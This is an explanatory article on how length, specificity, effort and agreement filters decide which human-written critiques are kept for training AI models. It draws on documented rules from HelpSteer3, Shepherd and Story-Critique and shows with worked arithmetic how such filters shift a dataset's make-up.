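# How filters for length, detail and effort change which human feedback trains AI models

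## What is written human feedback, and why is it filtered before training?

Written human feedback is a person's comments, in ordinary language, on something an AI model has produced. One kind is the critique, in which a person explains what is wrong or right with a model's answer and sometimes how to fix it. Many critiques come from annotators, people, usually paid, who judge or comment on model answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use critiques to improve a model's answers or to train a second model that judges them. They rarely use every critique they collect. They commonly apply a simple test first and keep the comments that are long or specific enough, show signs of effort, or are consistent with what other annotators said.

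Few researchers have tested these filters directly on critiques. Much of the evidence about the filters comes from research on annotation in general, survey methodology and peer review. It is easier to establish how developers gather and use critiques, because they describe this in papers about their datasets and models.

### One answer and four critiques

Take an invented case. A woman tells a chatbot that her father is 80 and has been taking two tablets a day for four weeks from a bottle of 90. She asks how many should be left. The model answers:

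> He will have taken 56 tablets, so 44 should be left. Count them while he is out of the room, so that he does not find out you are checking.

Ninety minus 56 is 34, so the sum is wrong. The advice about counting in secret is not a factual error, but some readers will object to it. Four people comment on the answer:

- The bare verdict: "Wrong."
- The exact correction: "90 minus 56 is 34, not 44."
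- The style comment: "The answer is clear but reads rather coldly, given that the person asking is obviously worried about a parent. It could open with a sentence of sympathy, set the calculation out on separate lines so that it is easier to follow, and finish by offering more help. Shorter sentences and a warmer, more conversational tone would also make it nicer to read."
- The value objection: "You shouldn't count a grown man's pills behind his back. Ask him."

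The style comment is 62 words long but misses the error. The exact correction is seven words long and contains everything a reader needs to fix the sum.

### Critiques and preference labels

Much training on human judgment uses preference labels rather than critiques. A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better, without reasons. Suppose an annotator compares the answer above with another that says 34 but gives the same advice about counting in secret. She picks the answer with 34. Her label carries at most one bit of information. It does not record that she chose on the basis of the arithmetic, and it cannot record the value objection, because both answers share that fault.

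Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback for text generation, that neither scores nor rankings capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output. Scoring several qualities separately helps only a little. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3*, a dataset of critiques from the chip company NVIDIA, that a low mark for correctness does not show where the mistake is in a response of thousands of words. Scores and rankings are quick to give, though, and a training algorithm can use them as they are, whereas written feedback first has to be converted into something the algorithm can optimise.

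### What developers do with critiques

The most direct use of written feedback is to train a critic model, which writes critiques of answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one at OpenAI to imitate written critiques, and its comments helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In the HelpSteer3 system, one model drafts an answer, a critic comments on it and a third model edits the draft. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, fine-tuned an open model on at most 1,000 critiques and revisions. Its revisions of ChatGPT's answers beat the originals 56.6% of the time after one round and 65.9% after five. With so few examples, the choice of which ones to keep presumably matters a good deal.

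Another method turns critiques into better answers and trains on those. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call it imitation learning from language feedback, and it has three steps:

1. Refine. A model receives the input, a first output and a human critique of that output, and writes several revisions (five, in their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts).
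2. Select. A model reads each revision and answers yes or no to whether it incorporates the critique. The revision with the highest probability of "yes" wins.
3. Fine-tune. The developers train the original model further, so that it produces the winning revision from the input alone, without seeing the critique.

The annotators in that experiment had to name the most important shortcoming of each summary, in whatever form they liked. When the researchers combined the method with a reward model trained on preference labels, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

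The four critiques of the tablet answer would lead to different revisions. The bare verdict leaves the reviser to find the fault unaided. The exact correction produces an answer containing 34, while the style comment produces a kinder answer that may well still contain 44. The value objection produces an answer that tells the daughter to talk to her father. The critiques that survive filtering therefore determine which of these answers the model learns to imitate.

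Critiques can also inform a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score answers, and whose scores developers then use to train another model. The older, scalar kind outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually reward it for picking the answer that the human label favours, but with two options it can be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30% of correct picks, while in mathematics, where a right answer is hard to hit by chance, such mismatches were rare. They therefore added human critiques to the reward:

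- −1 if the output has an invalid format;
- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer;
- 1 if it picks the right answer but its critique does not match the human one;
- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and the main arguments of the two critiques overlap enough, with λ a weight between 0 and 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, refine the matching. Their system learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. It then counts the points that the model's critique gets right (m), omits (u) or misstates (e), and scores the critique as 2m / (2m + u + 2e). If the list has three points, a critique that gets one right scores 0.5 if it omits the other two and 0.33 if it misstates them. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples came with human critiques, and the system applies what it learns from those to the other 48,000, which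 have only labels.

Both designs use the human critique as the standard for a good critique. If filtering kept only the style comment out of the four, a model that caught the wrong sum would earn no bonus for it, because its critique would share no argument with the reference. Both teams took their human critiques from HelpSteer3, so the rules NVIDIA's researchers used to select critiques also shaped the reference data for other people's models.

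### Where critiques come from

Paid annotators supply the most orderly feedback. HelpSteer3 used more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, hired through two vendors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preference labels. Its annotators were paid $28 to $90 an hour and also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

Internet forums are a cheaper source of written feedback. For Shepherd, a critic model from Meta, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) treated posts on Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit communities as questions, top-level comments as answers and replies to those comments as critiques. Many replies were jokes or follow-up questions, and some disputed true statements, so the team had to filter them using keywords such as "incorrect", vote counts and whether the author edited the answer after the reply appeared.

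The third source is the remarks users make during a chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort them into praise, rephrased requests, requests for clarification, statements that the answer is wrong, and statements that it is wrong with a correction. Our bare verdict and exact correction are examples of the last two. Estimates of how common such remarks are differ widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, much of it no more detailed than "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user turns. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since they count even a rephrased request as feedback.

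### Why developers filter, and why cheaply

Some annotators, called spammers, submit answers without doing the task. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets whose makers had identified 19 of 123 annotators (15%) and 40 of 207 annotators (19%) as spammers. These annotators gave ratings rather than written critiques, so the figures only suggest how common spammers are among people who write feedback.

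Honest comments can be useless or misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that users in one of their two collections often praised a model for complying with a harmful request, so praise is a poor guide to what a model should do more of. When the researchers used the content of negative remarks to generate training data, the trained model improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

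Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such remarks are too noisy to use. They planted errors in good answers and had models repair them with and without feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. On real user remarks, the same model's success rate was 53% with feedback and 26% without. They attribute earlier disappointing results to automated judges. When only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34 to 54% of real cases. The result for real remarks is less certain because the automatic test of whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human checkers there (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also isn't evidence for using unfiltered remarks, because the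 researchers had already asked a model to discard any remark that should not apply to everyone who asks the same question, such as a late request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This left 47.9% of the remarks. Whether the value objection about the tablets would pass that filter depends on whether the model treats it as a principle or a preference.

Experts could read every critique, but this is expensive. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, took around fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code. At that rate, 10,000 critiques would take more than 8,000 hours, and a second expert would have to repeat much of that work to verify them. The contractors still missed many of the bugs that colleagues had inserted. For Shepherd, expert-written critiques of simpler material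 cost $8 each.

A program can easily count words or seconds, and such a count can be a reasonable proxy for quality. When Scheurer and colleagues compared ways of choosing among revised summaries, the longest summary beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the model-based selection they adopted. But that experiment tested revisions, and a long summary may be good for reasons that don't apply to a long criticism.

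### Four filters

| Filter | Rule | What it is meant to stand for | Likely effect on the four critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Drops critiques below a set number of words or characters | Substance | With a 50-word minimum, only the style comment survives |
| Specificity | Keeps only critiques that name, locate or correct a particular fault | Usefulness for repair | Keeps the exact correction, drops the bare verdict; the other two depend on the grader |
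| Effort | Drops work or workers showing signs of carelessness, such as fast completion or a failed attention check | Attention and good faith | Puts the two shortest critiques at risk, since both take seconds to write |
| Agreement | Drops judgments, items or annotators that differ too much from the others | Correctness | Puts the value objection at risk if few other annotators share it |

An attention check is a question or instruction planted to catch people who are not reading. Specificity is the hardest of these properties to compute, so developers often have a model judge it. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to grade programmers' comments from 0 to 5, on the basis that good feedback should "specifically point out the problem". Agreement is also hard to measure, because two free-text comments rarely match word for word. Developers tend to compute it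 from the rating that accompanies each comment, so a filter can discard a critique because its rating differs from others, without anyone having considered the reason the annotator gave.

Projects often combine several filters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a labelling project on commonsense reasoning about duration, required at least five seconds per task. It then repeatedly discarded the annotator with the lowest estimated competence until agreement in each batch reached a set threshold. High agreement after such a procedure is partly a result of the discarding. By contrast, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 did not filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose data was very poor.

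### Filtering afterwards and requiring beforehand

Strictly speaking, a filter acts on critiques that already exist, but developers can get a similar-looking dataset by setting requirements before anyone writes. HelpSteer3's annotators were told to write 50 to 250 words. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with worked reasoning, admitted only annotators who matched an expert standard on at least 80% of a 30-item test. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) screened and trained experts to critique video captions, and had them revise each critique until a model used it to rewrite the caption with full accuracy. In their experiments, how well the trained models did depended on how accurate, complete and constructive the critiques were.

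A length filter discards an exact seven-word correction after someone has written it. If there is a fifty-word minimum instead, the writer knows the rule in advance and will either pad the correction or skip the task, so length becomes a poor measure of how much they had to say. A recruitment test excludes them before they have written anything.

Filters and requirements set beforehand also leave different records. A developer who keeps the critiques a filter rejects can calculate a retention rate, the share of a group's critiques that survives, and compare it across groups. A requirement set beforehand leaves no rejected critiques to inspect. In practice, the critiques a filter rejects are often lost anyway. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and asked researchers who had reported removing spammers for the unfiltered data. They ended up with two datasets that still contained the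 spammers' responses, labeled as such, and had several annotators' answers to each question.

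## Which rules have real datasets used to keep or drop critiques?

Many of the filtering rules appear in researchers' descriptions of how they built the datasets they released. Four of these descriptions cover critiques: HelpSteer3, Shepherd, Story-Critique (a collection of comments on fiction) and the data OpenAI used to train its critic model in 2022. Two sister datasets of HelpSteer3 contain ratings and preference labels instead, but their developers documented agreement filters more fully. All of these are developers' accounts of their own work, and they give the wording of a rule more often than a count of what it removed.

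### Rules about length

Story-Critique has the simplest length filter. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) gathered 1,378,696 comments, each attached to a passage in one of more than 80,000 unpublished stories, and trained a model to match passages with fitting criticism. Some comments were empty or contained only "lol", "good" or "haha", so the researchers removed every pair in which either the comment or the passage had fewer than eight characters. This removed about 75,000 pairs, around 5.5% of the dataset.

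Of the four critiques of the tablet answer, only the bare verdict, with six characters, would fail this test. The exact correction has 26. The limit on passages would drop a pair if the comment was attached only to the misspelt word "recieve", which has seven characters, however useful the comment was. Negative comments in Story-Critique were on average twice as long as positive ones, so a higher minimum would probably have removed praise faster than criticism, whether or not the longer comments were better.

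For HelpSteer3, with its range of 50 to 250 words, Wang and colleagues also required English and a fixed opening: "The response is", then one of five grades (not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly), then "helpful". The opening thus contains a rating, and several of the later filters depend on it. The critiques came out at these lengths:

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Responses | Mean critique length (characters) | Standard deviation |
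|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37,276 | 438.3 | 147.6 |
| Science and engineering | 9,836 | 446.3 | 151.9 |
| Coding | 18,404 | 518.6 | 190.8 |
| Multilingual | 16,126 | 339.2 | 110.4 |
| All | 81,642 | 437.8 | 163.5 |

English prose averages about six characters per word, counting the space, so fifty words is about 300 characters. The multilingual critiques average only slightly more than that, and one standard deviation below their mean is 229 characters, or about 38 words. Many critiques therefore probably fell below the fifty-word minimum and stayed in the dataset. The researchers report no later step that removed short critiques, so the range seems to have been a guideline for writers rather than a length filter.

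They attribute the differences to the tasks. Multilingual prompts tended to be simple and needed little fact-checking, while coding prompts gave annotators concrete faults to point out. Another possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is that many of the multilingual annotators were writing in a second language.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took the prompts and answers from HelpSteer3 and asked annotators to choose the better of two answers and justify the choice in one or two sentences. Justifications had to be 10 to 50 words long, whereas critiques in HelpSteer3 had to be at least 50. Of the tablet critiques, only the style comment fits the HelpSteer3 range, and only the value objection, at 12 words, fits the range for justifications. The two ranges don't contradict each other, because justifying a choice is a different task from critiquing a single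 answer, but a comment's length alone is weak evidence of whether a project would have accepted it.

### Rules about content

At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues told annotators to be as specific as possible, to avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better", and to cover one issue per critique. Annotators listed their critiques roughly from most to least severe, on a four-step scale from minor to critical, with each step about twice as severe as the one below. They had to write at least one critique of any answer they rated below 7. The researchers' account of the instructions gives no word range.

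In one variant, annotators also assigned each critique to a category and highlighted text. Accuracy and coherence critiques required a highlight in the answer. Coverage critiques, which say that a summary left something out, required a highlight in the source passage, because the missing information appears only there. The remaining category, a catch-all called "other", required no highlight. The value objection about the tablets would presumably have gone there.

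The team describes no later step that dropped vague or brief critiques. They instead checked the annotators, by looking at how often colleagues found fault with the answers an annotator had written, and by comparing rankings on the roughly 5% of tasks that they gave to ten people. The training set contained 34,471 critique tasks, 15,277 of them on the summaries the paper mainly studies.

Forum users receive no such instructions, so Wang and colleagues relied on keywords to select critiques for Shepherd. They considered a critique valid if the answer was largely right and the reply suggested an improvement, or if the answer was wrong and the reply pointed this out. They searched for phrases such as "agree", "indeed" and "that's right" to find the first case, and "wrong", "incorrect", "disagree", "beg to differ" and a few more to find the second.

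Among the four tablet critiques, only "Wrong." contains a listed phrase. The exact correction would enter the dataset only if the person who wrote the answer then edited that answer, because such an edit also qualified a critique for inclusion. Such a keyword list finds people who say outright that they disagree, and some of them explain why. For example, one reply that the researchers print from their training data begins "You are obviously wrong, because". People who simply give the right figure are harder to find with this method.

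In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with machine-written critiques, because their trained critic often described an answer without suggesting any improvement. They estimated that ten of its comments contained about two usable criticisms. They generated more comments, up to 64 per answer, and ranked them by how often they contained five words: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". As the number of usable criticisms rose from 2 to 16, the edited answers' score on a benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 87.0 to 89.0, although the confidence intervals overlap. The gain could come from the larger supply of comments as well as from the ranking. This ranking would place the style comment about the tablets above the exact correction, because the style comment contains "but" and the correction contains none of the five words.

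For the model that edits answers, the team filtered the human critiques twice more. They removed every critique that opened with "perfectly helpful", reasoning that it contained no suggestion. They also wanted to remove critiques that the human editors had not acted on, so that the model would learn to apply every comment it received. They had no record of which comments each editor had used, but each editor had written a summary of the changes. The team had a language model check whether the summary addressed the issues raised in each critique, and dropped the critiques for which it answered "no". An average of 2.3 critiques per answer remained, out of a maximum of three.

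One of their examples shows how much depends on the opening formula. A user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model replied with a list of eight aspects of destination weddings. Three annotators commented:

- The first called the response "mostly helpful" and spent the rest of 52 words praising it.
- The second also called it "mostly helpful" but said that the point about "unique experiences" was generic and did not need its own entry.
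- The third called it "perfectly helpful" and praised it for 56 words.

The human editor deleted the entry on unique experiences and left the rest unchanged. Neither the first nor the third comment suggested a change, but the researchers mark only the third as excluded.

Another weakness of the test against editors' summaries is that it removes critiques the editor did not act on, even if they were correct. Early in the project, some editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary. When the researchers inspected samples of these disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suspected that editors were reluctant to identify faults that would mean more work for themselves. They had such edits redone, but the weakness remains, and demanding critiques are presumably the most likely to be removed.

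Editors also never saw answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful" or "not helpful". The researchers reasoned that the best answers could not be improved and that the worst needed rewriting from scratch. The editing data therefore contains no critiques of the worst answers.

Wang and colleagues filtered critiques for Shepherd by type of error. Besides the forum replies, they bought critiques from expert reviewers, who saw the correct answer alongside the faulty one and sorted the faults into categories. The team then removed all feedback in two categories because they found it "not helpful", but gave no figures to support that judgment. "Redundancy" covered repeated or unnecessary information, and "consistency with context" covered quantities, characteristics or names that did not match those in the question. The team also removed items that reviewers had flagged as too complex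 or as having a faulty reference answer, which left 1,317 examples.

Reviewers can file the same fault under different categories, and their choice can determine whether the comment is kept. In the tablet answer, 44 is the number left if the bottle held 100 tablets instead of 90. A reviewer who wrote "90 minus 56 is 34" would file the fault under arithmetic, and the comment would be kept. A reviewer who wrote "The bottle held 90 tablets, not 100" could reasonably file it under consistency with context, and the comment would be dropped.

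### Rules about votes and agreement

A critique can name a particular fault and still be mistaken, so Shepherd also filtered critiques by score (upvotes minus downvotes). If a critique suggested an improvement, it needed a score of at least 2, and the answer needed at least 10. If it claimed an error, it needed a score above 2 and higher than the answer's. A correction with a score of 25 was therefore dropped if the answer had 40, though some of the answer's votes may have been cast before the correction appeared. To keep the dataset varied, Shepherd also kept only the highest-scoring critique from each post, so if two people corrected different errors, one correction was lost.

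HelpSteer3 filters critiques by their opening grades instead of by votes. Three to five annotators commented on each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three whose grades agreed most. Their inspection of early data had suggested that outliers "tend to be mistaken", such as an annotator who finds an answer slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful. Since the rule compares only grades, it can also remove a lone annotator who has spotted a real fault. If the remaining three still differed widely, for instance with one "perfectly" and one "slightly", the team dropped the prompt, taking the gap as a sign that one or more annotators had overlooked or misunderstood something important. If so, dropping the prompt also discards the critique by whoever did notice it.

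The researchers do not say how many HelpSteer3 critiques these two rules removed. There are figures for an earlier dataset in the series, though it consists of ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators in the United States score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The selection worked as follows:

1. Three annotators rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it.
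2. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most.
3. The vendor had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.
4. The team dropped both answers to a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points.

The last step removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole process, the vendor and the researchers excluded roughly half of all annotations. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra pair. If that average covers everything collected, discarding two of the five ratings for those samples removed about 12% of annotations, and the last step brings the total to about a fifth. Most of the exclusions must then have come from the vendor's reviews and the removal of whole annotators, but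 the paper gives no separate count for either.

Agreement rose at each stage. The researchers measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa that squares the distance between two scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After the final cut | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
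| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The first rise has mixed causes. During this period the team clarified its guidelines for awkward cases, which may well have improved the ratings, but it also discarded outliers and annotators. The second rise is easier to interpret because nobody rated anything again. The final cut removed every remaining gap of three or four points in helpfulness, which the squared measure penalises most, so agreement on helpfulness was almost bound to rise. It rose by 0.085, while agreement on correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, rose by 0.078. Agreement on complexity and verbosity, which hardly track helpfulness, rose by only about 0.01 each. Selection alone would produce this pattern. The researchers acknowledge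 that annotators can differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding, and they chose a maximum gap of two points as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each sample, Wang and colleagues kept the three choices that agreed most, dropped the sample if these were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They released samples whose average rounded to zero but did not train reward models on them.

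No sample on which the three retained annotators disagreed about which answer was better can have reached the reward models. If two annotators choose −1 and one chooses 1, the spread is exactly two, so the sample passes the spread check, but its average of −⅓ rounds to zero, which excludes it. Any stronger conflict, such as −2 against 1, has a spread of at least three and fails the earlier spread check. Kappa in the released data is 0.890 overall and 0.857 in the multilingual part, which the researchers credit partly to the removal of outliers and contested samples.

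Annotators for the same dataset could also declare that neither answer was valid, and one such vote was enough to remove the sample.

### Rules about language, form and subject

Some rules exclude critiques because of how people express them or who writes them. HelpSteer3's annotators had to write in English even when the answer was in one of 13 other languages, so an annotator who noticed that a Korean sentence sounded rude had to explain why in English. Shepherd's expert reviewers were native English speakers with strong writing skills and at least a high-school education.

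In Shepherd's forum data, Wang and colleagues removed any example containing a link, image or video because their model handled only text. This rule removed a reply that corrected a date and linked to the evidence, but could keep one that asserted the same date without evidence. Wang's team also checked for profanity. For Story-Critique, Matiana and colleagues kept comments that quoted the story but replaced quotations of four or more words with a placeholder, because a model could otherwise match a comment to its passage by the shared wording. This replacement may remove the words that showed exactly where the fault lay.

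Rules that exclude answers also exclude the critiques people would have written about them. The HelpSteer3 team tried to remove prompts and answers that were harmful, profane, biased or about illegal activities, and asked annotators to skip any that remained. The critiques therefore largely lack people's moral objections to such answers. The team also skipped prompts from real chats that called for answers of more than 2,000 words or came with more than 4,000 words of input, because judging them would have taken more effort than the vendor contracts covered.

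### How often researchers report their rules

Few annotation projects document their procedures this fully. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a human-checked test set, the model's output matched the final labels in 79.9% of cases, about as often as two human readers agreed with each other. The tasks covered all kinds of annotation, so the results are only indirect evidence about critiques.

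The papers stated how the researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and how many items the annotators worked on for 86.0%. They reported much less about quality. Only 34.1% of tasks had usable guidelines, 24.0% had information about the annotators' language proficiency, and 18.7% had a description of their training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect papers to report ten details for every task, including filtering after annotation. A statistical model grouped such filtering with other quality-control measures and found that papers that built a dataset reported these measures substantially more often than papers that used human judgments to evaluate a model. The year of publication made little difference after accounting for this difference in purpose.

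HelpSteer3 and Shepherd belong to the better-documented kind because their makers set out to build datasets. A company that collects critiques only to evaluate or improve its own model has less reason to publish its rules. As the researchers point out, teams may use procedures they don't report, so the lack of any mention of a filter in a paper is weak evidence that there was none. The researchers' rates may also be too favourable, since they searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation.

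### The documented rules compared

The last column lists what each rule excludes by construction, whatever the merit of the critique.

| Dataset | Rule | Stated reason | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 50 to 250 words, in English, with a fixed opening | None | Brief corrections and comments in other languages, if annotators comply |
| HelpSteer3 | Keep the three most agreeing critiques | Outliers tend to be mistaken | Up to two critiques per answer, those with the most unusual grades |
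| HelpSteer3 | Drop prompts on which those three differ widely | Someone missed or misunderstood something | Every critique of the most contested answers |
| HelpSteer3, for editing | Drop "perfectly helpful" critiques | They suggest no improvement | Praise with that opening, but not praise that opens with "mostly helpful" |
| HelpSteer3, for editing | Drop critiques that the editor's summary does not address | The model should learn to apply every comment | Criticism that the editor ignored, right or wrong |
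| HelpSteer2 (ratings) | Drop samples with a helpfulness gap above two points | Less noise without losing too much data | About 10% of samples, those with the sharpest disagreement |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (labels with justifications) | Drop samples with any "neither is valid" vote | Earlier practice | Comparisons in which one annotator rejected both answers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Drop spreads above two points; train on no ties | The task was too subjective, or annotators missed something (for spreads) | From reward-model training, every sample whose retained annotators prefer different answers |
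| Shepherd, forum replies | Require a keyword or a later edit to the answer | Jokes and follow-up questions are not critiques | Corrections that use no listed phrase and prompt no edit |
| Shepherd, forum replies | Vote thresholds | Some critiques dispute true statements | Corrections less popular than the answer they correct |
| Shepherd, forum replies | One critique per post | Diversity | All but the most popular critique |
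| Shepherd, forum replies | No links, images or videos | The model handles only text | Corrections that link to their evidence |
| Shepherd, expert reviews | Drop "redundancy" and "consistency with context" | Not helpful | Comments on padding and on misread details |
| Story-Critique | At least eight characters in comment and passage | Very short comments are unhelpful | One-word verdicts and comments on single short words |
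| OpenAI's critiques (Saunders and colleagues) | Be specific, with one issue per critique | None | General verdicts, before anyone writes them |

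## How can a simple cut-off change the make-up of a dataset?

A filter changes the make-up of a dataset whenever it keeps a larger fraction of one group's critiques than of another's. The size of the change is a matter of arithmetic, and the same formula holds for any filter and any kind of data:

new share = old share × the group's retention rate ÷ the overall retention rate

Suppose 1,000 people comment on the tablet answer, and 200 of them object to counting the father's pills in secret. Their objections tend to be short. A length filter keeps 80 of the 200 (40%) and 560 of the other 800 (70%), so 640 comments remain. The objections made up 20% of the comments before filtering and make up 80 of 640, or 12.5%, afterwards.

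A filter that removes little of a dataset overall can still cut one group's share a good deal. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. C4's makers had dropped every page containing a word on a block list. This filter kept 92% of the whole collection, reducing it from 395 million documents to 365 million, but only 63% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language, which fell from 447,032 to 280,604. Their share of the collection fell by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%. Many of the labelled documents were not in African American Language, because the classifier was unreliable. Even where it gave a probability above 50%, native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents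 they checked.

### A 350-character cut-off applied to HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3's published statistics allow a similar calculation for critiques. Suppose a developer dropped every critique shorter than a hypothetical cut-off of 350 characters, or about 58 words. Wang and colleagues give only the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in each part of the dataset, so the calculation has to assume a shape for their distribution. The simplest choice is the normal, or bell-shaped, curve.

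The next step is to calculate how many standard deviations the cut-off is from the mean and look up the fraction of the curve above that point. This gives (350 − 339.2) ÷ 110.4 = 0.10 for multilingual critiques, with 46% of the curve above the cut-off, and (350 − 518.6) ÷ 190.8 = −0.88 for coding critiques, with 81% above it.

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Share before | Estimated retention rate | Share after |
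|---|---|---|---|
| General | 45.7% | 72.5% | 47.7% |
| Science and engineering | 12.0% | 73.7% | 12.8% |
| Coding | 22.5% | 81.2% | 26.4% |
| Multilingual | 19.8% | 46.1% | 13.1% |
| All | 100% | 69.4% | 100% |

Before the cut there are 1.1 coding critiques for every multilingual one, and after it there are 2.0. A cut-off of 200 characters would lower the multilingual share only from 19.8% to about 19%, but a cut-off of 500 would lower it to about 4%.

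These estimates assume that lengths follow a normal curve, but real lengths cannot be negative and usually have a long tail on the right. A log-normal curve, which has such a tail, gives a multilingual share of about 12% at 350 characters and 6% at 500, so the conclusion does not depend much on the choice of curve. The calculation also assumes that each part has the same number of critiques per answer, because the published shares count answers rather than critiques. The annotators had already been working to a fifty-word minimum, and the same cut-off might remove far more comments written without one.

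If Wang and colleagues are right that multilingual prompts gave annotators less to say, the cut-off would remove these critiques because the task was easy, however carefully the annotators had done it.

### How filters compound

If passing one filter makes a critique no more or less likely to pass the others, the filters' retention rates multiply. For example, three filters that each keep 90% of group A's critiques and 70% of group B's would together keep 73% of A's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 34% of B's (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the groups started out equal in size, B's share would fall to 44% after one filter and 32% after three. A developer who checked each filter separately would find the same moderate gap three times and could easily miss the larger combined gap.

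Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove a related result for hiring in two stages, an interview and then a job offer. Among qualified candidates, the ratio between two groups' final success rates is the product of the ratios at each stage. This holds even if the stages are not independent, as long as the second ratio counts only people who passed the first stage. A later stage can therefore offset an earlier one by favouring the other group. But they point out that if only one or two minority candidates reach the interview, the employer can hire at most those one or two. A filter on critiques is even more limited, because it can restore the balance only by discarding more of the group that earlier stages favoured.

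In practice filters overlap, because a text that fails one test is more likely to fail another. The three filters above would keep 90% and 70% if they all removed the same critiques, and 70% and 10% if no two filters removed the same critique.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, provide figures from which one can see how much real filters overlap. They took pages from 10.3 million websites, grouped the sites by topic, and applied the rules that DeepMind had used to filter web text for its language model Gopher. One rule required at least 50 words. Others limited repetition or required at least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "of". Fashion sites lost the most pages, and law sites were among those that lost the fewest:

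| | Fashion | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Pages failing the length rule | 33% | 13% |
| Pages failing the repetition rules | 25% | 9% |
| Pages failing the common-word rule | 20% | 5% |
| Loss to these three if they were independent | 60% | 25% |
| Actual loss to all the rules | 47% | 19% |

Under the length rule alone, a law page was 1.3 times as likely to be kept as a fashion page. With all the rules applied, the effects compounded to 1.5 times, less than the 1.9 times expected from three independent filters. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the heavily filtered topics, they found that many listed product names or specifications, and the original pages had probably relied on pictures. The rules therefore removed some pages because of their format.

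### From groups to opinions

The same reasoning applies to opinions. Let S be 1 if a critique passes the filter and 0 otherwise. Let Y be a number representing the critique's opinion, for example 1 if it objects to the secret counting and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is the average over all critiques collected.

1. E[S] is the overall retention rate.
2. The average opinion among the survivors is E[SY] ÷ E[S], because multiplying by S sets every rejected critique to zero.
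3. The difference from the original average is E[SY] ÷ E[S] − E[Y], which equals (E[SY] − E[S]E[Y]) ÷ E[S].
4. The expression in brackets is the definition of the covariance of S and Y, so the shift is Cov(S, Y) ÷ E[S].

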